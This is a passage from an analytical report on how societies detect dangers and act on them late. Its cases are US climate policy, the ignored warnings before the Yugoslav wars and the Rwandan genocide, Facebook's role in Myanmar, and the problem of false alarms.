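American membership of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 accord under which countries set their own targets, has changed with the president. According to Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026), the country joined in 2016, left in November 2020, returned in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. A month later it gave notice that it was also leaving the 1992 treaty, an exit that the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) dates to 27 February 2027.

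Other countries did not follow the United States out of the Paris Agreement, and some climate action continued within the United States despite disagreement there. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024. Texas, which Republicans govern, produces more wind power than any other state, and landowners can lease land to wind companies whatever they think about climate change. But the fall in solar costs resulted partly from earlier recognition of the problem, because Germany and China had subsidised solar power when it was expensive. The American government can also slow the growth of clean energy. By January 2026 it had cancelled billions of dollars in clean energy awards and halted activity on all major offshore wind projects, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the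 Paris Agreement (Again)* (2026).

Elsewhere, agreeing that the danger exists has not been enough. CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement* reports that the UN talks of November 2026 collapsed, mainly over phasing out fossil fuels, although the draft text expressed "deep concern" about warming. According to the same draft, current national plans would lead to just over 2.5°C of warming if fully carried out, compared with projections of more than 4°C before the Paris Agreement.

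Alternation between the parties also gives other governments good reason to discount any American promise meant to last longer than a presidency. Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance* reports that Democratic politicians at those talks promised their country would return. Representative Yassamin Ansari acknowledged that they had already told partners once that Donald Trump's first term was an aberration.

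### Does division block its own recognition?

A society that fragments and loses its shared facts may also lose the ability to notice that this is happening. Suppose, using invented numbers, that outside pressures fragment another 3% of a society each year, and that a fully united society could repair 5% a year. Suppose also that repair weakens in proportion to the share already fragmented, because those people no longer cooperate. At 30% fragmentation, the society repairs 3.5% a year and recovers, but at 50% it repairs only 2.5% and gets steadily worse. The turning point is at 40%, and the society passes it without any sudden change.

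The American climate dispute supports one part of this argument by showing that recognition of a danger can become less widely shared while the evidence for it grows stronger, and that action can then depend on who won the last election. The dispute also extends to sources of information. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 71% of Republicans thought the news exaggerates global warming, while 65% of Democrats thought the news underestimates it.

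For division to reinforce itself, the failure to recognise a danger must also cause more division, and a warmer climate does not obviously do that. It is also unclear which came first. Political polarisation may have split opinion on climate change, or climate change may have been one of many issues that politicians chose to fight over.

Party division did not remove the ability to recognise the danger. Scientists kept measuring temperatures, most Americans kept accepting their explanation, and courts and foreign governments acted when Congress did not. In Pew Research Center's survey, about four in ten Republicans under 30 blamed human activity for warming, compared with 8% of those aged 65 or over. The gap between the parties may therefore narrow as younger Republicans replace older ones, unless the young change their minds as they age.

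Fragmentation could be harder to recognise than climate change because it has no equivalent of the temperature readings that scientists and foreign governments could act on. But supporters of both parties already complain about political division, whereas many Republicans do not think warming is a problem. The climate case makes it plausible that polarisation delays people's recognition of its dangers, but gives little reason to think it makes recognition impossible.

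### The case in five steps

| Step | Reached | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | November 1965: Johnson's advisers warn about carbon dioxide | No |
| Believed by experts | 1979: the Charney panel; near-unanimous by the 2000s | No |
| Salient to decision makers | June 1988: Hansen's testimony | Partly, from the late 1990s, as the parties divide |
| Given priority | From 2009, under Democratic presidents | 2017–2021, and again from 2025 |
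| Acted on in a binding way | 1997: the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified; 2010: American limits for vehicles | February 2026: the EPA repeals the limits |

The recognition lag for the United States is 45 years from the 1965 report to the 2010 vehicle limits, or 31 years counting from the Charney panel. For the countries that accepted binding limits at Kyoto, it is 32 years from the 1965 report. The American limits lasted 16 years, though the courts could still restore them.

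## Yugoslavia and Rwanda: accurate warnings of social collapse that governments did not act on

Political division slowed American action on climate change, but in Yugoslavia and Rwanda division was itself the danger. In both cases, people with the power to respond received written warnings before the mass killing began. American intelligence agencies predicted in October 1990 that Yugoslavia would break up violently. In January 1994 the commander of the United Nations force in Rwanda reported that a militia might be preparing to exterminate the Tutsi minority. The Yugoslav wars killed more than 100,000 people over the following decade, and the genocide in Rwanda killed at least half a million in about a hundred days.

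### What the American agencies predicted

Yugoslavia was a federation of six republics whose peoples differed in language and religion and had fought one another during the Second World War. Josip Broz Tito, the communist leader who had held it together since the war, died in 1980, leaving a presidency that rotated among the regions and could do little unless they all agreed. By 1989 the average income was about $12,600 in Slovenia and $1,500 in Kosovo, and the richer republics resented paying for the poorer ones. The ruling party's congress collapsed in January 1990 when the Slovenes walked out and the Croats refused to continue without them.

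In 1990 the Director of Central Intelligence issued *Yugoslavia Transformed*, a National Intelligence Estimate, which is the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. It predicted that the federal state would stop functioning within a year and probably dissolve within two. The main reason it gave was that the institutions that had spanned the whole country no longer could. The Communist Party was in disarray, and much of the country thought the army served the Serbs. The estimate also predicted that Serbia would block the loose confederation that Slovenia and Croatia wanted, and that voters in those republics would not accept a federation dominated by Serbia. Economic reform was the best hope for unity, but even successful reform would not be enough. Yugoslavs were losing their trusted common institutions and their ability to act together, which is fragmentation in the sense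 used in this report.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| The federation stops working within a year and probably dissolves within two | Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, and Bosnia and Macedonia had followed by the spring of 1992 |
| Albanians in Kosovo begin a long armed uprising | Kosovo stayed mostly quiet until the late 1990s |
| Organised war between republics is unlikely | War began in Croatia in 1991 and in Bosnia in 1992 |
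| Serbia stirs up Serb minorities in Croatia and Bosnia | It did so in both |
| The United States and Europe can do little to preserve unity | Nobody can tell, because they made no determined attempt |

The two errors are connected, because the analysts expected a revolt in Kosovo to tie down Serbia's forces. When no revolt came, those forces were free to fight elsewhere. The estimate called Bosnia the greatest threat of large-scale violence between Serbs and Croats, but it discussed Kosovo at much greater length. An official who took it literally would have expected riots and terrorism, not the almost four-year siege of Sarajevo. Later assessments were more accurate. The CIA's *Yugoslavia* (March 1991) called civil war "a distinct possibility", and a memo that December put Bosnia at the centre of every doomsday scenario.

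### Disbelief or helplessness?

The estimate had no apparent effect on American policy. To find out why, Treverton and Miles (2015), in *Unheeded Warning of War*, interviewed officials who had served at the time and read the recorded recollections of others. The CIA's research centre sponsored the study. In *The intelligence of policy*, Treverton (2010) had earlier called the people who wrote the estimate his predecessors and described their foresight as awe-inspiring. The 2015 study lists the estimate's mistakes, but it is still largely an intelligence insider's account of why other people failed to listen.

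Some officials did not believe the warning. The State Department had long assumed that Yugoslavia would survive and become a democracy with American guidance. Marten van Heuven, who commissioned the estimate, recalled that senior policymakers dismissed it as exaggerated. The first person assigned to draft it had concluded that the Yugoslavs would muddle through because the alternative was so terrible, and van Heuven gave the job to someone else.

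Other officials believed the estimate but saw nothing useful to do. David Gompert, who handled European affairs at the White House, said that it had confirmed what he already knew, but that he had needed "some course of action the consequences of which would not be horrible". Robert Gates, who became head of the CIA in 1991, recalled that he and two other senior officials, Brent Scowcroft and Lawrence Eagleburger, knew the region's history well and saw almost no chance of fixing the conflict.

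Treverton and Miles suggest that this expertise made the senior officials reluctant to believe the country was finished, and also made their pessimism more influential. It is hard to see how one person could be both reluctant and pessimistic at the same time, since someone who expects a country to hold together has no reason to despair of saving it. The officials may have been hopeful in 1990 and despairing by late 1991. They may also have remembered being more pessimistic than they were, because it is less embarrassing to have been helpless than to have been wrong. But Eagleburger, at least, was worried early. He came back from Yugoslavia with a grim assessment in February 1990, eight months before the estimate. American embassies then warned European governments, which responded "with a yawn", according to the American ambassador in Belgrade.

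A third group of officials thought the problem could wait or belonged to someone else. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the Soviet Union was breaking up. James Dobbins of the State Department thought the long notice had counted against the warning, because officials could put off a crisis that was a year away. European governments asked Washington to wait until after Serbia's elections in December, and White House staff reluctantly agreed. The United States left Yugoslavia to the Europeans, even though the estimate had predicted that they would not use what leverage they had. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defence, judged that the region was not important enough to American strategy to justify sending troops.

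Better evidence might have persuaded those who doubted the warnings, but not those who felt powerless to act. The political scientist Josip Glaurdić argues that the White House already had detailed intelligence, including clear evidence that Serbian president Slobodan Milošević's regime was mainly responsible for the crisis. If he is right, another accurate report would have changed little.

Several officials told Treverton and Miles that the estimate should have offered some options. Van Heuven replied that it was not meant to recommend policy and that the agencies would not have supported it unanimously if it had covered more issues. He has a point, but the estimate considered only whether outsiders could preserve Yugoslavia. Even if they could not, they might have been able to make its end less violent, for instance by insisting on guarantees for minorities before recognising new states.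 Outsiders did have some influence by 1995, when NATO bombing and American diplomacy helped to end the Bosnian war, although Croatian and Bosnian victories on the ground had also made a settlement easier.

### The cable from Kigali

Rwanda had a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority. In August 1993 its Hutu-led government signed a peace agreement with the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel army, and the United Nations agreed to supervise it. That same month the UN published a report by its investigator Waly Bacre Ndiaye, who had found that attackers were targeting Tutsis solely because of their ethnicity and discussed whether the word "genocide" applied. Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who was planning the UN force, did not know about the report. His team thought the force needed about 4,500 troops, the United States suggested a symbolic 100, and the Security Council approved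 roughly 2,500.

*Request for Protection of Informant* (Dallaire, 1994), sent to UN headquarters in New York on 11 January 1994, reported the claims of a senior trainer in the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia. The man said he had been ordered to register every Tutsi in the capital, Kigali, and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes, and that the militia also planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent, the best in the force. He offered to reveal a store of at least 135 weapons if the UN protected his family. Dallaire intended to act within 36 hours, though he admitted that it might be a trap.

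Headquarters forbade the raid. In replies sent in the name of Kofi Annan, then head of peacekeeping, it said that seizing the weapons went beyond the force's mandate and that the overriding consideration was to avoid anything that might lead to the use of force. It told Dallaire to inform Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, and three Western ambassadors instead. Habyarimana said he knew nothing and promised to investigate, but he never reported back. His party's president reportedly ordered the militia to hand out its weapons faster. Officials in New York repeatedly refused Dallaire's further requests to search for weapons. They remembered Somalia, where peacekeepers and American soldiers had died in 1993.

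The cable looks more conclusive now than it did then. The National Security Archive has reconstructed the story of the informant, Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, from court records and UN documents. He showed a peacekeeper weapons at the party's headquarters and three other sites, but he also exaggerated his importance and lied about having had commando training. His bosses suspected him of selling the militia's guns. Belgian military intelligence distrusted him, while the French embassy found his story plausible but warned that it might be disinformation. Even after the genocide, judges at the international tribunal for Rwanda were not convinced that the army had armed the militia to exterminate Tutsis, because it might have been preparing for more fighting with the rebels. UN officials therefore had some reason to doubt the warning in January, but this did not justify doing so little to check it.

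The UN's independent inquiry, published in December 1999, blamed a lack of resources and will. It accepted headquarters' cautious reading of the mandate, because the Security Council had deliberately weakened the force's powers over weapons. It therefore did not condemn the refusal to allow the raid, although people often cite it as if it did. It condemned the failure afterwards to brief the Secretary-General or the Council, keep pressing Habyarimana or ask for a stronger mandate. The UN also threatened to withdraw if the peace process stalled, although the cable had warned that extremists wanted the Belgians to leave. Seizing 135 weapons would hardly have prevented the genocide, in which most killers used machetes and other simple weapons, but leaving the weapons in place showed the militia that nobody would interfere.

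On 6 April 1994 someone shot down Habyarimana's plane, and within hours soldiers and militiamen were setting up roadblocks. The next day Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its troops. On 21 April the Security Council cut the UN peacekeeping force to a minimum. By then mass killing was clearly under way, and television soon showed bodies floating down rivers, yet several governments avoided the word "genocide". The Council authorised a larger force on 17 May, but few countries offered troops, and it reached full strength only months later. Disbelief may explain part of the response in January, but not the response in May, when governments already knew about the killing.

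How much an earlier intervention could have achieved remains disputed. The inquiry concluded that 2,500 soldiers should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in 2000 that the killing was so fast that an American intervention launched as soon as the genocide was evident would have saved only about a quarter of the eventual victims. That would still have been more than 100,000 people. If he is right, the chance to act in the months before April mattered even more.

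### Hate radio and the decision not to jam it

Hutu extremists close to the president founded the private station Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in 1993. It won listeners with popular music and informal, funny presenters, who also called Tutsis "cockroaches" and accused them of plotting to enslave the Hutu. After 6 April the presenters urged people to guard roadblocks and look for Tutsis, and read out the names and whereabouts of people to hunt down. The station had threatened Landoald Ndasingwa, an opposition minister under UN protection, and soldiers killed him and his family on the morning of 7 April.

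Dallaire and human rights groups wanted someone to jam the station, and the United States had aircraft that could do it. In a memo of 5 May 1994, the Pentagon official Frank Wisner called jamming "ineffective and expensive". He cited the mountains, international law on broadcasting and the cost of the aircraft, about $8,500 an hour. At that rate, a month of continuous flights would have cost about $6 million, so money was not a serious obstacle. The terrain was a better reason to hesitate. The United Nations inquiry later concluded that governments should have found the will and the funds to jam the station, and that the UN should have had its own radio station in Rwanda, as Dallaire and his civilian superior had proposed in February.

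The case for jamming also depended on how much the broadcasts contributed to the killing, which nobody had measured. Simply comparing listeners with non-listeners would be misleading, because people who already hated Tutsis may have been more likely to tune in. In a 2014 study, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott avoided this problem by comparing villages whose reception differed because of Rwanda's hills. When two villages are equally far from a transmitter and alike in altitude, population and access to roads, but a ridge blocks the signal to one of them, which village can receive the station is close to random. If more people joined the killing in the village with a clear signal, the broadcasts are a likely cause.

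He calculated reception in about 1,000 villages from the terrain and the position and power of RTLM's two transmitters. He measured violence by the number of people community courts later prosecuted in each village, about half a million in all. Villages with better reception had more people prosecuted, both militia members and ordinary civilians. Militia violence also rose in villages near those that could hear the station, probably because militias recruited and attacked across village boundaries. He estimated that about 51,000 people, roughly 10% of the participants, would not have taken part without the broadcasts.

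The political scientist Scott Straus argued in 2007 that RTLM was not a primary cause of the genocide. Many Rwandans had no radio, where and when killing began did not match the station's reach, and many of its most violent broadcasts came after the killing was well under way. Most of the roughly 200 imprisoned perpetrators he interviewed said that officials, neighbours or other men had drawn them in face to face. Straus thought the radio probably reinforced violence that others had started. Perpetrators may not know what influenced them, or may prefer to blame an official who ordered them to kill, but his conclusion is compatible with an estimate that attributes 90% of participation to other causes.

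There are other objections to the 10% estimate itself. Gordon Danning argued in 2018 that being able to receive a station is a poor measure of listening to it, and that what is known about Rwandans' radios and listening habits makes a large effect doubtful. Court records are an imperfect measure of violence because villages where almost every Tutsi died had few witnesses left. The ridges that blocked radio signals may also have kept out militias, though Yanagizawa-Drott's controls for terrain and roads should remove much of that problem.

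The estimate could also be too low. If an official heard RTLM in Kigali and sent orders to every village in his district, participation would rise in villages with and without a signal, and comparing them would not detect the increase. For the same reason, the study cannot establish whether the genocide would have happened without the station. It also does not separate persuasion from coordination. Broadcasts could have made some listeners hate their neighbours, or told people who already hated them that the authorities approved. Facebook's role in Myanmar later raised a similar question, because hatred spread on the platform while leaders organised violence.

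Successful jamming would have saved some lives, but it could not have prevented the full 10% if it had begun in May, when much of the killing was over. Wisner's memo came twenty years before Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, and a government that waits for evidence of that quality will usually act too late.

### Two failures, step by step

| Step | Yugoslavia | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | February 1990: Eagleburger's visit; October: the estimate | August 1993: Ndiaye's report; January 1994: Dallaire's cable |
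| Believed by experts | October 1990: the American agencies agree | Partly in early 1994; beyond doubt by late April |
| Salient to decision makers | Briefly in 1990, then from June 1991, when fighting starts | April 1994 |
| Given priority | 1995 | Not during the genocide |
| Acted on in a binding way | September 1991: a UN arms embargo; 1995: bombing and a peace agreement | 17 May 1994: the Security Council authorises a larger force |

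In both cases, outsiders detected the danger before the violence began and at least some of them believed it was real, but it became a priority only afterwards, if at all. The reasons differed. Washington had a confident forecast about Yugoslavia but no plan, while in Rwanda Dallaire had a small plan but nobody had fully checked his informant.

The recognition lags were short compared with those for leaded petrol or climate change, but a lag of months can be worse than one of decades when the harm happens quickly. The arms embargo came 11 months after the estimate, and the Security Council's decision came four months after the cable. The embargo left Serb forces with most of the federal army's weapons while the Bosnian government struggled to get any. The new troops for Rwanda arrived too late to stop the genocide, which took a hundred days.

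Almost all of this evidence concerns foreign governments and the UN, which had little to lose and could leave, as Belgium did. People in a dividing society cannot leave so easily, and their own government usually has more power to intervene, so they might recognise the danger sooner and do more about it. They might also do worse, because the people in charge may be causing the division. The Director of Central Intelligence's estimate reported that newspapers under Milošević's control were inflaming Serbian nationalism, and Rwanda's extremists already knew of the danger because they were creating it. The estimate also said that many Yugoslavs feared bloodshed, but judged this fear too weak to hold the country together. US government files cannot show how many ordinary Yugoslavs or Rwandans saw the violence coming, or what they could have done about it.

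The two cases are also famous because the warnings were right, and signals that look clear in hindsight may have been hard to tell from false alarms at the time. The warnings were still unusually specific. The estimate gave a deadline of two years, and Dallaire named a militia and offered to find its guns. Warnings about AI-driven fragmentation have no such deadline, and officials who could put off acting on Yugoslavia for a year would find it much easier to put off acting on AI.

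## Facebook in Myanmar: recognition after the violence

Unlike the extremists in Rwanda, who spread hatred through a radio station they controlled, Buddhist nationalists and army officers in Myanmar used Facebook, a platform owned by an American company whose software helped decide who saw which posts. From 2013, activists and researchers warned Facebook that people were using its service to call for violence against Muslims. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove about 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. In 2018 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, admitted that it had done too little, but it is much less certain that the company could have prevented the killing.

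### A country that went online almost at once

Until 2011 Myanmar's military rulers censored the press and kept mobile phones scarce, and a SIM card could cost hundreds of dollars. Only 1.1% of the population used the internet in 2012, according to *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a Reuters investigation (Stecklow, 2018). Foreign operators entered the market in 2014, the price of a SIM card fell to about $1.50, and millions of people went online for the first time on a smartphone. By 2018 Facebook had 18 million users there, about a third of the population. Shops often installed the app on new phones, and some operators let customers use it without paying for data. Many people got their news mainly from Facebook, and for most users it was effectively the internet.

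Facebook had hardly anyone who could read posts in Burmese. Stecklow found that in 2014 it had one content reviewer who spoke the language, a contractor in Dublin, and that a second started in early 2015. Automated filters were little help because many phones in Myanmar encoded Burmese letters in a non-standard way that the software could not reliably interpret. The encoding problem was a real obstacle, but it was also a reason to hire more people who could read Burmese.

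Cost does not explain the shortage of reviewers. By June 2018, about 60 people were reviewing content from Myanmar. Even at $50,000 each per year, which is probably too high, the team would have cost $3 million a year, less than 0.01% of Facebook's 2017 revenue.

### Four years of warnings

In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian documentary maker, met Facebook's head of communications and public policy in California and told him about hate speech against Muslims in Myanmar. The next year local activists started a campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", against online hatred. Researchers and activists also joined a private Facebook group where they could raise problems directly with company staff.

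In July 2014, a false story that Muslim men had raped a Buddhist employee spread on Facebook with help from the nationalist monk Ashin Wirathu. Two people died in the riots that followed in Mandalay. The city calmed down after the authorities blocked Facebook, but they also imposed a curfew, so it is unclear how much the block helped.

In May 2015 David Madden, the founder of a technology hub in Yangon, told employees at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could play the role that radio had played in Rwanda. He and his colleagues contacted the company "many dozens" of times over several years.

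 Madden told Stecklow that he wasn't sure what the company had done in response.

In 2015 Facebook published its rules in Burmese and released stickers from the Panzagar campaign for users to post under hateful messages. Activists later complained that the ranking system counted the stickers as engagement and showed the messages to more people. In 2017 the company began deleting posts that contained a common slur for Muslims, but it also removed harmless posts because the Burmese word for chickpeas contains the same syllables.

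In September 2017, during the army's campaign, chain messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists that Muslims would attack on the 11th, and warned Muslims that Buddhists would. Local groups reported the messages to Facebook. The company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, later credited its systems with detecting them. He apologised after six of the groups replied in an open letter that they had detected the messages themselves, and that the messages had spread for days before anyone stopped them.

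Most of these warnings were about mobs like the one in Mandalay. They did not predict that the army would clear a region of its Rohingya inhabitants, although Madden's comparison with Rwanda came close. But Facebook did not need an exact forecast to hire people who could read Burmese.

### What the company admitted, and when

On 25 August 2017 Rohingya insurgents attacked at least 30 security posts, and the army began its "clearance operations" the same day. The International Court of Justice later put the number of Rohingya dead at about 10,000 and found that all or part of 392 villages had burned, according to WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026). Facebook banned the insurgents within weeks, but the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, kept his accounts for another year.

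Facebook came under pressure from abroad in 2018. In March a UN investigator said that it had "turned into a beast". In April American senators questioned Zuckerberg, who promised to hire dozens more Burmese speakers. In August Stecklow reported that more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims were still online, including one from December 2013 that held up Hitler as a model. The next day Facebook said that it had been "too slow", according to NDTV's *Facebook says it was too slow to fight hate speech in Myanmar*. On 27 August a UN fact-finding mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. The same day, Facebook banned Min Aung Hlaing and removed 52 pages and 18 accounts, which together had almost 12 million followers.

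Facebook had also hired BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, to assess its conduct. BSR kept editorial control of the resulting *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). Summarising the report for Facebook in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) wrote that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using the platform to foment division and incite violence. Many news outlets treated this as a confession. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the report anodyne and argued that its findings did not support that reading. An assessment like BSR's can identify failures but cannot measure how much violence they caused.

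In its response, Facebook (2018) reported that it had acted against about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of the year. It said it had found 63% of the hate speech before any user reported it, up from 13% in late 2017. These percentages exclude hate speech that nobody found, so they don't show how much remained.

### How the platform could have made matters worse

The usual explanation has four steps:

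1. Facebook ranked posts by how likely each user was to react to them. From 2017 its formula gave an emoji reaction, such as an angry face, five times the weight of a like, so a post that enraged people could outrank one that more people merely liked.
2. Users could pass a post on to all their friends with a tap or two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people see a rumour at first and its audience doubles every 12 hours. A moderator who removes it after one day has let it reach 400 people, but after four days it has reached 25,600.
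3. Army officers secretly ran pages that seemed to be about pop stars, beauty or general news. Once the pages had followers, the officers used them to spread hostility towards the Rohingya, and readers had no reason to suspect a common source.
4. Little corrected the false stories. The company had few reviewers, independent newspapers were young and weak, and a dull rebuttal attracted fewer reactions than the rumour.

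There is strong evidence that the army secretly ran Facebook pages. Facebook itself removed many of them, and UN investigators later examined 43 pages and found more than 10,000 hateful posts from the second half of 2017. The shortage of reviewers is also well documented. The role of ranking is harder to establish, because outsiders have not seen records of what the software showed users in Myanmar in 2017.

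Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) makes the most detailed case against the ranking system. It draws on interviews with Rohingya refugees and on internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to one document from 2019, the company had compelling evidence that features such as recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished. According to another, a video of Wirathu got most of its views because Facebook had suggested it to people watching something else. This is direct evidence that recommendations spread hatred in Myanmar, but it dates from 2020, after the violence of 2017.

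Amnesty International concluded that Facebook's algorithms had substantially increased the risk of mass violence, and that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the harm. Under the UN's principles on business and human rights, a company can contribute to an abuse by making it easier or more likely, even if the abuse would have happened anyway. Amnesty could therefore be right about Meta's contribution even if Facebook made little difference to the number of deaths. Amnesty also argued that Meta "knew or should have known" what its systems were doing. The years of warnings are good evidence that it should have known. Proving that its executives did know in 2017 is much harder, because it depends on what they privately believed.

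### How much difference did Facebook make?

Amnesty International notes that the UN mission asked for an independent and thorough study of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence. No study has yet isolated that effect. Mobile coverage in Myanmar varied from place to place, as RTLM's signal did in Rwanda, but operators built towers first where customers had money, so places with and without a signal differed in other ways. The worst violence was concentrated in three townships. Many of the soldiers came from elsewhere, so a comparison of villages in Rakhine, the Rohingya's home state, would miss any effect of posts the soldiers had seen before they arrived.

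Research elsewhere suggests that social media can increase violence on a smaller scale. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and 2017. Attacks rose with the amount of anti-refugee content on Facebook, especially in towns where more people used the platform. This link largely disappeared during local internet outages, which suggests that online hatred did not merely reflect existing hatred. In Russia, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that the spread of the social network VK increased ethnic hate crime, but only in cities where nationalist parties had already been popular. Both studies concern crimes by individuals or small groups, and an army that acts on orders may respond to different things. Experiments on feed ranking measure attitudes and behaviour online, so they don't show how social media affects an army's violence either.

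The persecution of the Rohingya is much older than Facebook, and the army did not need Facebook to attack them in 2017. About 200,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 1978. A 1982 law denied most Rohingya citizenship, and about 250,000 more fled in the early 1990s. In 2012, when almost nobody in Myanmar was online, violence in Rakhine killed around 200 people and drove about 140,000 from their homes.

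The army may have found Facebook more useful for winning public support. Regan reports in *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* that some Buddhist civilians joined in the massacres. Many more people elsewhere in the country defended the army. Years of posts describing the Rohingya as invaders probably made both more likely, though state newspapers and nationalist monks spread the same message. The comparison with fragmentation is also limited because Myanmar's Buddhist majority was largely united over the Rohingya. The chain messages of September 2017, which gave each side its own false warning, are a closer match to fragmentation.

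### The court's judgment and the claims against Meta

Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in 2019. On 19 November 2026 the court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, its first such finding against any state. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the judges found the army had organised a Facebook network to promote hostility towards the Rohingya, and treated this as part of the evidence of the army's intent.

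The court nevertheless rejected Gambia's separate claim that Myanmar had incited private citizens to commit genocide. According to *בית הדין הבינלאומי לצדק בהאג*, from the Israeli news site Davar, the judges thought some army posts did try to encourage violence against the Rohingya, but were not convinced that whoever wrote them meant to destroy the group, or that readers understood the posts that way. The six dissenters doubted the finding of genocide itself. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), they thought the evidence, even if fully proven, did not conclusively establish an intent to destroy the Rohingya.

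The judgment makes the army's use of Facebook much harder to deny, but it does not address Meta's liability or the effect of Facebook's ranking system, because the court only hears disputes between states. Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California in December 2021 for more than $150 billion, but American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Refugees had also asked Meta for $1 million for education in the camps, and it refused. Amnesty International wrote that, as of September 2022, Meta had not provided an effective remedy.

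Some of what the company learned may not have lasted. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) warns that hate speech against Rohingya refugees is surging in the Southeast Asian countries where they now live, while social media companies have cut back on moderation.

### The case in five steps

The dates below concern the danger that Facebook was helping to spread hatred and violence in Myanmar, not the wider danger to the Rohingya.

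| Step | Local groups | Facebook | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 2013–14: activists notice and track hate speech | November 2013: Callan tells a senior executive | March 2018: UN investigators warn them publicly |
| Believed by experts | July 2014: the Mandalay riots confirm their fears | August 2018: the company says it was too slow | August 2018: the UN mission reports |
| Salient to decision makers | From 2014, but they have no say over the platform | April 2018: senators question Zuckerberg | April 2018: the same hearing |
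| Given priority | From 2014 | 2018: the company hires many more reviewers | Not in Myanmar's case |
| Acted on in a binding way | They have no power to do so | August 2018: it bans the army's commander, by its own choice | October 2022: the European Union adopts the Digital Services Act |

The recognition lag is almost nine years if it ends with the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, but only within the European Union. It is almost five years if it ends with Facebook's ban on Min Aung Hlaing, which the company could reverse at any time. Facebook could have acted much faster than a parliament, since it needed no vote or treaty to hire reviewers or change its ranking. But people in Myanmar had no practical way to make it act, and it made its largest changes only after foreign journalists, senators and UN investigators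 had taken up their complaints.

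## False alarms and the cost of heeding every warning

People remember the warning that Facebook could play the role radio had played in Rwanda because mass violence followed. If the militia in Kigali had disbanded in the spring of 1994, Dallaire's cable would probably be forgotten. Such cases can show how sound warnings fail, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all warnings are sound.

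### Cases chosen by how they ended

Researchers call it selection on outcome when a study chooses its cases by how they turned out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts issue 1,000 credible warnings and 40 come true. A historian who studies the 40 disasters will find a credible warning before every one, and may conclude that leaders should always listen. An official who had to judge all 1,000 in advance would have seen 960 come to nothing. The European Environment Agency publishes a well-known collection of ignored warnings, and only five of the 34 case studies in its second volume describe precautionary action.

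Knowing how a case ended also makes that ending seem more likely. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each possible result had been. He told some of them that a particular result had occurred. They rated that result as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

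In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) studied why the United States was unprepared for Japan's attack in December 1941 despite having so many warnings. She distinguished signals, which point to what is really coming, from noise, the mass of incomplete and conflicting information around them. Some intelligence did point to Pearl Harbor, but according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had made the United States less vigilant.

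American listening stations picked up nothing from the Japanese aircraft carriers after 26 November, and naval intelligence concluded that the carriers were still in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) point out in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* that a fleet crossing the open Pacific to make a surprise attack would have been just as quiet. In their reconstruction, radio silence was 80% likely whether the carriers were at home or crossing the Pacific. The silence was therefore good evidence that they were not near China, where they usually transmitted more, but it did not help to distinguish between the other two possibilities.

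### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tested a common argument against cautious regulation, that governments waste money on dangers that turn out not to exist. They collected 88 cases, mostly from a handful of works, that had been described as over-regulation or needless scares, and checked each against reviews by scientific bodies. They judged only four to be false alarms.

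| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| An alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| The claim ignored part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu vaccination in 1976 |

Besides the vaccination campaign, the false alarms were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, a decision to plant extra maize in case a disease returned, and the long American reluctance to approve irradiated food. The saccharin warning was a reasonable mistake, because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats and scientists found only later that the mechanism did not seem to apply to people.

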